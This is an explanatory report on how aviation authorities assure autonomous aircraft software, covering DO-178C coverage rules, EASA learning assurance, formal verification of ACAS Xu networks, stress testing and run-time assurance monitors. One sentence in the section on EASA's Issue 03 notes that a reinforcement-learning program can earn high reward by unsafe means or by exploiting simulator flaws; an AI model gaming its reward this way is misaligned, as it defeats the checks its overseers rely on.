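# Assuring autonomous aircraft that make decisions in flight: testing, runtime monitoring and human oversight

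## How aircraft are approved and what changes when software decides in flight

Certification is how a government authority determines whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both developed their methods for aircraft whose behaviour engineers could specify in advance, with a pilot on board to handle anything the engineers had not foreseen. Those methods are poorly suited to autonomous aircraft, whose software chooses a route, a manoeuvre or a landing site during the flight.

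The safety of a flight today depends on three kinds of oversight by the aviation authority. The authority approves the aircraft's design and checks that each aircraft built to it is in a condition to fly. It licenses the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It also oversees the operator, meaning the airline or cargo company, and approves its training and procedures. In the United States, an aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate and an operational approval to enter the national airspace, according to *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* by the NASA researchers Neogi, Young and Dill. The FAA, the American authority, can rely less on one kind of oversight and more on another. In a trial programme, it certified several cargo drone operators while waiving airworthiness requirements for their initial operations. Wing Aviation received the first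 such operator's certificate in April 2019.

Design approval relies heavily on the pilot. *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues, quotes the American rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. In an emergency, the pilot may break any flight rule in the same part of the code, but only to the extent the emergency requires. Designers count on having a pilot with this responsibility and authority. The FAA revised its guidance on system safety in 2024, after Congress had instructed it to have manufacturers document certain failure modes clearly, along with the time pilots take to respond to them.

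### From hazard to software level

Approval of a design starts with a hazard assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped working or worked incorrectly in each phase of flight. For example, if an automatic landing system disconnects with a warning at 300 metres in fog, the crew climbs away and tries again. If it follows a false path without a warning just above the runway, people may die. These two failure conditions of the same function differ greatly in severity, partly because the crew has time to act only in the first.

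The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance on classifying failures by severity for large aeroplanes. The usual scheme has five classes, each with a matching software level.

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerated frequency on a large airliner | Software level | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About one in a billion flight hours | A | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
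| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About one in ten million | B | Every statement and decision |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About one in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or extra work for the crew | May be more frequent | D | None |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | None |

The level determines how much care the developers must take and how much of it they must document. For the aircraft and its systems, they follow SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). The FAA recognised the previous edition as an acceptable method in a 2011 circular. ARP4754B leaves software to DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. Under DO-178C, the developers turn each system requirement into software requirements, then into more detailed ones,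 and then into code. They keep a record that links every piece of code to the requirement it serves. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised.

Suppose the landing software must disconnect when the aircraft is below 60 metres and either its two height readings disagree or it has lost the guidance beam. One test in which the system disconnects may be enough to cover every statement. To cover the decision, testers add a test in which it stays connected. For Level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome while the other two stay the same. This takes four well-chosen tests, whereas trying every combination would take eight. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but needs only about eleven tests.

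The DO-178C process provides good evidence that a program meets its requirements and contains no code beyond them, but it can miss mistakes in the requirements themselves. It also doesn't produce a failure rate. Pumps wear out, so engineers can run many of them and count failures per hour. A software error produces the same wrong result whenever the conditions that trigger it recur, and the process doesn't measure how often they will. Civil practice reflects this difference. As Costello and Adams (2023) explain in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems Within United States Naval Aviation*, engineers assign acceptable failure probabilities to hardware and assurance levels to software. For software, the figure of one in a billion therefore rests on a judgement that level A work leaves no dangerous error behind, and no practical amount of testing could measure it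 directly.

Civil authorities are strict about the level once it is set. A civil aircraft whose software falls short of the required rigour may not receive its certificate, whereas American military authorities may accept the risk. Civil authorities are more flexible about which level an aircraft needs. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, suggests that level D may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control.

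### Four properties that are easily confused

Discussions of autonomous aircraft often confuse four properties of software: that it decides in flight, that it is non-deterministic, that it learned its behaviour from data, and that it is still learning in service. Each property causes a different problem for the people who must approve the software. Costello and Adams, reporting on a 2021 summit of US military, civil and industry specialists, describe automated functions as deterministic and autonomous functions as "typically non-deterministic". This distinction is understandable but does not always hold.

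The software on a small NASA test drone makes decisions in flight but remains predictable. When something goes wrong, the drone can return to its launch point, land at a prepared or unprepared site, come down immediately, or hold its position. According to Neogi and colleagues, the software chooses a response by looking up the current risk assessment and the state of the autopilot in a table. A reviewer can read every entry in that table, even though nobody knows before take-off which response the drone will need.

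EASA's March 2024 concept paper defines a system as deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. A system can fail this test without using machine learning. A route planner that draws candidate paths at random is non-deterministic unless its designers fix the sequence of random numbers. A planner that stops when its time runs out may also be non-deterministic, if other programs on a shared processor slow it down on some runs and not others. This is a problem for certification because a passed test no longer guarantees the same result when repeated, and Sarathy and colleagues call repeatable tests a cornerstone of certification. Some of the confusion about non-determinism comes from overlooking that a system's surroundings can be part of its input. A drone that turns left one day and right another may be deterministic if the camera image counts as part of the input, as it should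 under EASA's definition.

Collision avoidance is one example of learned behaviour. TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, follows rules that engineers worked out scenario by scenario. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces those rules with weighted risk models that the FAA describes as products of machine learning. The computation takes place on the ground, and the aircraft carries the finished result.

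When software keeps learning in service, its control laws keep changing, so nobody can inspect their final form beforehand. Sarathy and colleagues cite work by Claire Tomlin's group at Berkeley in which an uncrewed rotorcraft learns to control a vertical descent while flying it. The FAA separates "learned" from "learning" systems for this reason. An authority can examine each new version of a learned system before release, but with a learning system it would have to approve the learning process itself, which the FAA still regards as a research topic. Flight controls that retune themselves after wing damage have what EASA calls adaptivity, which a fixed formula can provide without learning.

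### Why a frozen network is hard to test

A neural network that has finished training is a long calculation. It multiplies the input by stored numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and repeats this through many layers. The weights no longer change, so the same input gives the same answer, provided the processor does the arithmetic the same way each time. Chance affects training through the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The FAA roadmap classes learned systems as fixed and deterministic, but a few pages later it refers to "the stochastic nature of AI".

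Even a deterministic neural network cannot be tested exhaustively. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. Ordinary software can also have far too many possible inputs to test them all, but its testers can reason about groups of inputs. If a rule applies below 60 metres, heights of 20 and 40 metres take the same path through the code, and a few tests around the boundary can stand for the rest. A network's inputs do not fall into such groups. Its program performs much the same multiplications for every image, so a handful of images may execute every line and every decision in it. Testers can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage and learn almost nothing about the weights, which determine the network's behaviour.

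An engineer can explain why a line of conventional landing software exists by pointing to the requirement it implements. According to the FAA, nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a large neural network, because the trained network itself takes the place of the detailed requirements. The agency expects its existing rules to remain adequate for learned systems, since they require only that equipment perform its intended function and that any failures be mitigated to an acceptable level. But the usual way of showing compliance doesn't work for these systems, and the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that safety assurance here "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". EASA therefore decided in 2024 that, for the time being, it would accept no machine-learned component that needed assurance level A or B, the levels tied to catastrophic and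 hazardous failures.

### An engine failure with nobody on board

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft with two engines is flying 1,200 metres above the ground when one engine fails. The other engine cannot keep the aircraft at that height at its present weight, but it slows the descent to 2.5 metres per second. The aircraft therefore has eight minutes before it reaches the ground, and at an airspeed of 50 metres per second it can cover 24 kilometres in still air. An airport with a long runway lies 22 kilometres ahead, beyond a town. A short airstrip lies 9 kilometres to one side, and open farmland begins 4 kilometres away. With a headwind of 10 metres per second, the aircraft can cover only about 19 kilometres and cannot reach the airport.

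If software is to decide what to do after an engine failure instead of a pilot, its designers need an argument that its choice will be safe enough. An assurance case is one way to set out that argument. It starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each one, along with the assumptions behind that evidence. The main claim might be that after any single engine failure the aircraft will land without killing anyone, except with some very small probability that the aviation authority accepts. The claim would hold only within the operational design domain, the stated range of weather, light and terrain for which the designers built the function.

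| Smaller claim | Evidence available before flight | Open until the engine fails |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft detects the failure | Tests of the engine sensors and analysis of their faults | Whether the failing engine damaged anything else |
| It knows which sites it can reach | Measured descent rates on one engine at various weights | Height, wind, and any extra drag from damage |
| It chooses an acceptable site | Simulated emergencies and checked map data | People, vehicles or animals at the site, and other air traffic |
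| It flies there and lands | Analysis and flight tests of the autopilot on one engine | Gusts or damage beyond the tested range |

Much of this argument is ordinary engineering, and existing methods suit it well, but they are not enough for the items in the right-hand column. Neogi and colleagues list several problems that designers of uncrewed aircraft may be able to address only during flight, including unexpected interactions with the outside world, untested system modes, and safety-critical mission decisions. The engine failure could involve all of these at once.

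Choosing the landing site is the hardest part to settle early. With a look-up table like NASA's, reviewers can check that the aircraft will prefer a prepared site to a field, but not that the prepared site will be empty on the day. If a neural network judges from camera images whether a field is clear, the safety argument also depends on how well its training images represent unfamiliar fields. Somebody also has to decide in advance how a small chance of crashing in the town before reaching the site compares with a larger chance of hitting one person on a farm. Pilots have made such choices on the spot, without having to write down a general rule. Existing safety standards give little help with this decision for an aircraft with no passengers or crew because, as Neogi and colleagues point out, they concentrate on the people on board.

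According to the FAA, when automation takes over work that people used to do, responsibility also shifts from the human operator to the system's designer, who must state which duties remain with people. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether a pilot in command who is not on board and cannot intervene in time is still the final authority that the law describes. They also ask whether software may break a flight rule in an emergency, as a pilot may. The regulation they quote does not answer either question.

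### EASA's levels and three proposed answers

EASA sorts uses of AI by how much authority they leave to people. In the current wording, from a conference presentation (EASA, 2026), level 0 covers automated gathering and analysis of information with no link to a decision. At level 1, the system assists a person, who decides and acts. At level 2, the system may decide and act under the oversight of a person who can override it at any time. Level 3, advanced automation, covers operations with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA's 2024 concept paper divided level 3 into 3A, in which a person monitors remotely as a safeguard, and 3B, in which nobody supervises.

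The cargo aircraft could fall almost anywhere on this scale. If its software only suggests landing sites to a remote pilot who then flies the approach, it is at level 1. If it chooses a site and lands by itself while the remote pilot oversees the whole approach, can override it at any time and remains accountable for the flight, it is at level 2. It reaches 3A when the software has full authority to choose and land and a person only monitors from a distance as a safeguard. If the design lets it carry on alone after losing the radio link, that part of the operation looks like 3B. The levels don't measure how severe the consequences could be, and even a level 1 suggestion can lead to deaths if the pilot has no time to check it.

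European rules do not yet cover level 3, the top of the scale. EASA's first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, issued in November 2025, address levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to level 3, with comments due by 12 August, but the guidance is not binding. American work is also unfinished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

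Engineers and regulators have proposed three ways to close the gap. The first is to extend the proof completed before flight to the decision-making software, including the data and training behind any neural network. The second is to let that software fly without full proof while a simpler, fully assured system monitors it and takes control when the aircraft nears danger. The third is to keep a qualified person in charge of the flight, with the authority and practical means to overrule the software.

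## The case for proving safety before flight

Garmin Autoland, made by an American avionics company and already in service, is the best evidence that conventional approval can work for software that makes decisions in flight. It takes control of a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly it, selects an airport and lands there. Nobody knows before take-off whether it will be needed or which airport it will select, but the FAA approved it through the usual process for aircraft equipment.

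### An autopilot that selects its own airport

A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start automatically, for instance after a loss of cabin pressure, which can leave a pilot unconscious within minutes. The software then compares the airports within range on criteria including distance, fuel, runway length, wind, and the weather and terrain along the way. The runway must have a satellite-guided approach that guides the aircraft vertically as well as laterally. Autoland flies the route, announces the emergency by radio, lowers the landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

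Engineers can write all of these criteria beforehand. A database lists the airports and their runway lengths. A requirement might rule out any runway shorter than the aircraft's landing distance plus a fixed margin. Testers can then place a simulated aircraft at thousands of positions, with different winds and amounts of fuel, and compare each choice with the one the requirements call for. A reviewer can read the rule before the flight, as with NASA's look-up table.

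The FAA first approved Garmin Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. Each new aircraft type needs its own approval because landing distance and handling differ between aircraft. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland For Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* (Comoglio, 2026) reported one such approval on 30 September 2026, more than six years after the first.

Autoland's safety is much easier to argue because it is an emergency system. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in a million, and that Autoland then fails one time in a hundred. That would mean one accident in 100 million flights, whereas without Autoland nearly every incapacitation would end in a crash. If the same software landed a pilotless cargo aircraft on every flight, failing at the same rate, it would wreck one aircraft in every hundred landings. On an ordinary flight, the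 greater worry is that Autoland might start when nobody needs it, but a pilot can disconnect it.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Garmin's Autoland made an emergency landing at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Garmin confirmed that this was the system's first use outside tests and demonstrations, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had added Autoland only that February, King Air Magazine reported.

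Early reports described the pilots as incapacitated, but the operator corrected this and said they had remained conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). Heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reported that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. Autoland completed the whole sequence in a real emergency, but the two people on board could have taken over, and one success is weak evidence about a failure rate.

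For the cargo aircraft with a failed engine, designers could use the same method to choose between the airport and the airstrip. They could not use it for the farmland, because no database records what is in a field on a particular day. A camera and a trained neural network might supply that information, but then nobody can write down the rule that separates a clear field from an obstructed one.

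### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's method for such a network is learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes it as an extension of ordinary development assurance to data, training and model performance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, all work for aerospace companies that would have to follow the method. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

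Suppose the cargo aircraft's network has to judge from camera images whether a field is clear. The developers first define the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the aircraft will use the whole system. These might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, and farmland in northern Europe. They then derive a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the network, with ranges for whatever affects the image, such as the angle of the sun, the tilt of the camera, the distance to the field and the height of the crop.

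These descriptions serve some of the purposes that written requirements serve for conventional software. EASA treats them as a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the opening chapters of the agency's latest concept paper. An engineer can at least check that the network gave each answer under conditions its developers had prepared it for.

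The developers then set requirements for how complete the image collection must be and how accurately it must be labelled, and check the images against them. They might divide the ODD into six kinds of light, five surfaces, four seasons, five distances and four types of obstacle. That makes 2,400 combinations, so 200 images of each would come to 480,000. Random images of farmland would not be enough, because most would show common combinations, and a low winter sun on wet plough might hardly appear. The FAA gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health, which might work better for some ethnic groups than for others because of its training data. The designer would have to show that it works for all pilots.

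The developers divide the images into three sets. They train the network on the first, use the second to compare versions and adjust settings, and reserve the third for the final test. During training they record which data, settings and software produced each version, so that an investigator can later reconstruct how the installed network was made. If they want to claim that the training process reliably produces a safe network, EASA expects them to qualify the training tools. It prefers that they rely on those tools as little as possible and examine the finished network.

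Developers verify the trained model on images they kept back from training. They compare the network's performance with targets set beforehand and check that small disturbances, such as camera noise, don't change its answers. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new images than on those already examined. If a network misjudges 50 of 10,000 independent test images, or 0.5 per cent, a standard formula gives 99 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below about 2 per cent. This holds only if the test images are a fair sample of those the camera will capture in service. An error rate of 2 per cent would also be far too high for most safety functions.

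The last step is to check the model installed on the aircraft. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for a small onboard processor, often by storing its weights less precisely. They must document each conversion and show that it hasn't made the network perform worse. Under the draft industry standard that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, developers assess performance after integrating the software and hardware, because checking the pieces separately cannot establish how well the installed network performs. If they later change the processor or retrain the network, they must analyze which evidence still holds.

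The steps give an authority something to inspect at every stage, which is an improvement on test results alone. The weakest step is verifying the trained model, since even half a million images are a tiny sample of what a camera can record. Researchers can strengthen this step either by proving that a property holds for every input in a defined range or by searching for inputs that cause failures.

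### Proving a property of a neural network

The classic example of proving safety before flight involves ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. The original design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for much aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores each of the five possible advisories. The system then selects the advisory with the lowest score.

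In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked whether these networks had properties that any sensible collision-avoidance system should have. One was that the network must advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They defined this condition as exact ranges of inputs, including a distance of 250 to 400 feet and a direction between about 11 and 23 degrees to the left. The ranges contain infinitely many combinations of inputs, so testing could not cover them all.

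The proof depends on the simple function inside each network. Each of the network's 300 internal units passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If somebody knew which units were passing on their numbers, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, and a standard method could check whether any input breaks the rule. But each unit can do either, so there are 2 to the power of 300 possible combinations, a number with 91 digits.

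Most of those combinations can't occur within the ranges the property covers. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 3 and 4 and b is between 1 and 2, the result is always between 4 and 7. The unit is therefore always on, and the solver doesn't need to consider the case where it is off. Reluplex first solves the linear equations without strictly enforcing the on-off rule, then repairs any unit whose values break the rule. It splits the problem into two cases only when repairs keep failing. The search ends when Reluplex either finds an input that violates the property, which reveals a fault, or rules out every case, which proves the property for the whole range.

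Proving the strong right turn property for one network took more than five hours. The solver proved another property, about the scores for a distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a real fault in one network, which could advise something other than continuing a weak left turn or reporting no conflict when the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice had been that turn.

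Verification tools are now much faster. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which began in 2020, uses the ACAS Xu questions as a benchmark, and the leading tools answer all or nearly all of them within the limit of about two minutes each. They calculate bounds for many cases at once on graphics processors and split only the cases that remain uncertain. The competition has also included image classifiers with millions of weights, including one with about 138 million, but for these the tools usually prove only that a very small change to an image can't change the answer.

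Proving properties of individual advisories does not establish that the aircraft will avoid each other, because an encounter involves a series of advisories, each of which changes the next set of inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters by working backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly and an intruder that flew straight, they found encounters in which the networks allowed a collision. Five years of proofs about individual advisories had not revealed the problem. The result does not show that ACAS Xu as standardised is unsafe, because that version uses tables.

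Cameras raise a more basic difficulty because nobody can define a cow in a field as a range of pixel values, the way engineers can define "close and approaching from the left" with a few numbers. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) partly solved this problem in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained one network to produce runway images from an aircraft's position and heading, and connected it to a second network that steered the aircraft from those images. They could then prove, for a range of positions and headings, that the second network would keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway. The proof covers only images that the first network can produce, which may not include an unusual shadow or a patch of fresh paint.

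### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers can study a whole flight in simulation even when no proof is possible. Random simulation is an inefficient way to find rare failures, however, because a system that fails in one encounter out of a million takes about a million runs to fail once. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a search program that controls the disturbances and learns which ones bring the system closer to failing. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*.

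In each simulated encounter, the search program chose how the aircraft behaved from one moment to the next. It earned a large reward if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and otherwise lost points according to how far apart they had stayed. It also lost points for unlikely behaviour, in proportion to the logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the highest-scoring encounter is the most probable one that ends in a near collision. Engineers learn more from a failure that could plausibly happen, since almost any system will fail if pilots behave absurdly enough.

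The method found near collisions in the prototype. The researchers also developed a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which the new one fails and the old one succeeds. An authority deciding whether to approve a replacement for TCAS would want to see those cases.

In the cargo aircraft example, such a search could find a failure in the landing-site function. The long runway is just within the aircraft's range in still air, so the software might reasonably choose it. But a headwind averaging just over 4 metres per second would bring the aircraft down short of the runway, possibly in the town. Light headwinds are common, so a search program would soon find this failure. The designers could then add a margin for wind or make the software reconsider while the airstrip is still within reach.

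A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. The search program can vary only what the simulator includes, and it estimates which failures are likely from probabilities that engineers supplied. Stress testing is therefore much more useful for exposing design flaws than for certifying that a design is safe, and the statistical evidence for a very low failure rate has to come from elsewhere.

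### How far the authorities have gone

The European and American authorities, EASA and the FAA, broadly agree about these methods but differ in how they are introducing them. EASA is writing general requirements first and will then apply them to individual products, while the FAA prefers to approve individual products under its existing rules and generalise from what it learns.

EASA issued its first proposed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Bailey (2026) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. They leave out level 3, and they also leave out the detailed rules for separate parts of aviation, which a second proposal will contain. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses as of September,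 according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, the non-binding draft from June, extends to level 3. According to EASA's announcement, it also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns which ones earn a reward. Reinforcement learning suits decisions such as choosing a route, where the benefit of a good early choice may appear only much later. But there is no set of images with correct labels for an authority to inspect. The evidence has to cover the reward and the simulator, since a program can earn a high reward by unsafe means or exploit a flaw in the simulation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for machine-learning safety arguments to reinforcement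 learning and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting anything, a far easier case than an aircraft flying among other traffic.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 proposes that an independent oversight system could do the monitoring at level 3 instead of a remote person. It would also allow a function that demonstrably makes flying safer overall to qualify for the next lower assurance level, unless the function's failure could be catastrophic. The same reasoning helps Autoland, whose failures matter less because the alternative to using it is so bad.

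SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are drafting the detailed industry standard together under two numbers. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to networks that are trained on labelled examples and no longer change in service, up to level C. Developers can't use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

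| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 and rules for separate parts of aviation | Comments closed |
| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | Adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Binding rules | Comments closed in August |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Fixed networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning, security, human factors | Draft |
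| FAA roadmap, Version I | Principles, beginning with learned systems | Detailed certification rules | In use since July 2024 |

The FAA calls its roadmap a living document, but the July 2024 version appears to be the only one so far. Its main practical instruction is to start with functions whose failure would do little harm. Weitering (2024) noted in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that EASA's roadmap includes a forecast of fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA's has no such forecast.

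Collins Aerospace's work with the FAA illustrates the American approach. The company built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a calculation that needed much more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, explain that the company chose this level D function as a trial because a pilot always decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the history of its training data, and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the agency recorded the agreement in an approved paper. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an industry speaker says more generally, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance."

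The FAA is concerned that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. The agency wants measurements of the finished product, including its expected error, how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover every valid input. The criticism has merit because a careful process is weaker evidence for a network than for conventional software. In conventional software, people wrote each line for a stated reason and other people checked it. Careful training can still produce a network with dangerous behavior that no developer intended or noticed. But measurements depend on test data, and only a sound process gives grounds to trust those data. An authority therefore needs both, and for level A and B functions, neither American nor European authorities have yet agreed on how much of each would be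 enough.

### When the requirements leave something out

The main objection to proof before flight is that it can only show that software meets its requirements under stated conditions, and people can get both the requirements and the conditions wrong. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. To prevent the crew from using reverse thrust in the air, the designers had made it available only when sensors detected enough weight on both main landing-gear legs. One leg touched down well before the other. The wing spoilers, which help slow an aircraft, could deploy either under the same condition or when the wheels were spinning fast enough, but the wheels were sliding on water. For about nine seconds the crew had neither reverse thrust nor spoilers. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. A formal proof would have confirmed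 that the software met its requirements.

Supporters of design-time assurance can reply that this happened to conventional software, on an aircraft with a full crew. Aviation has always had incomplete requirements and has become safe by correcting them, as Airbus did when it later lowered the weight threshold. An authority that rejected learned software because its requirements were incomplete would also have to reject most of the fleet. A written ODD also gives developers a boundary they can defend, provided something on board can detect when the aircraft has crossed it.

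Developers can also look for omissions before anyone relies on the software. Stress testing finds some of them. EASA's latest concept paper also allows for shadow operations, in which a new function runs on real flights without controlling anything while its developers collect data. If the field-checking network repeatedly misjudged fields under plastic sheeting, they could add sheeting to the ODD and to the training images. In the meantime, keeping learned functions at level C or below limits the harm an undiscovered gap can cause.

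This reply is strong for Autoland and reasonably good for collision avoidance, where a few quantities describe most of what matters. It is weaker for a camera over open country. Before anyone thought of plastic sheeting, a field covered in it could have met every ODD condition for light, distance, season and visibility, and a check of those conditions would have found nothing wrong. Shadow flights will reveal the common omissions within months, but an aircraft may first meet a rare one when it has already lost an engine and has to land.

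## The case for limiting an unassured function during flight

An aircraft can be safe even if the software choosing its route makes mistakes, provided that another system catches every dangerous mistake in time. Run-time assurance (RTA) applies this idea. Suppose the cargo aircraft carries a planner that learned in a simulator to choose landing sites. Engineers add a small amount of software that they can develop to the highest level, rather than trying to prove that the planner will choose well in every emergency. The added software keeps checking that the aircraft can still reach safety, and it takes control from the planner just before the aircraft loses that ability.

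Limiting an unassured function during flight is attractive because checking a decision is much easier than making it. A planner choosing the best landing site must weigh the weather, runway lengths, other traffic, people on the ground and possible damage to the aircraft. A program can check that the aircraft can still reach one known airstrip with a few lines of arithmetic, using the aircraft's position, height and speed and an estimate of the wind.

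### Why a small assured system can be enough

The argument depends on the safety envelope, the set of states from which the recovery function can keep the aircraft within its limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, but it is already outside the envelope because no brakes could stop it in time. An RTA system has to act well before the aircraft reaches a limit, while the recovery function can still succeed.

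At short, regular intervals, the safety monitor predicts where the unassured function's command would take the aircraft by the next check. If the predicted state is inside the envelope, the monitor allows the command, and the aircraft is still inside at the next check. If the predicted state is outside, the recovery function takes over and, by the definition of the envelope, keeps the aircraft inside. An aircraft that starts inside the envelope therefore never leaves it.

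To write the same proof in symbols, let S be the envelope, x the present state, and F(x, u) the state at the next check after a command u. The system passes u on if F(x, u) is in S. Otherwise it uses the recovery command r(x), and F(x, r(x)) is in S whenever x is. So if the state is in S at one check, it is in S at the next, and by induction at every later one.

This proof holds whether the unassured function that issues the command u is a network with a billion weights or picks commands at random. Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety therefore doesn't become harder to verify as the function grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change the function. A Reluplex proof, by comparison, covers only the network that engineers checked. The RTA proof does assume that the sensors are right, the prediction is accurate and the envelope is correct, and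 designers need evidence for each assumption.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan, who called it the Simplex architecture and presented it as a safe way to upgrade a control system while it was running. A high-performance controller runs the system, and a simpler, highly assured controller protects the system from the first one's errors. Lui Sha applied the architecture to aircraft in 2001 in "Using simplicity to control complexity". By 2013, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory were calling this approach run-time assurance. In 2015, Schierman and colleagues extended it to several recovery functions and to every layer of control, from keeping an aircraft stable to planning missions for a fleet.

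Supporters also had an economic argument. *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reported that a simple autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182 and was sometimes worth more than the aircraft. Loss of control caused over 40 per cent of fatal accidents in small aircraft, and an FAA steering committee had found that fitting autopilots would halve such accidents at night and in cloud. Cheaper autopilots existed, but their makers had not produced the evidence that certification required. A demanding approval process can therefore lead to deaths by keeping useful equipment out of aircraft. Hook and colleagues, who included two FAA specialists, proposed letting a cheap autopilot fly under a certified monitor that would return control to the pilot if the aircraft approached an unsafe state.

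The standards body ASTM International published the first edition of its RTA standard, F3269, in September 2017. Hook and Skoog write in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that the FAA had called a NASA design for small drones "the golden ring for certifying autonomy", and that ASTM set up a working group to turn the concept into a standard. The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is broader, since designers can apply it to one part of an aircraft, such as its propulsion, and a person may act as the recovery function.

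In the second edition, Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed an example of an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. An RTA system keeps the autopilot within limits whatever it learns, and a pilot can also disconnect it.

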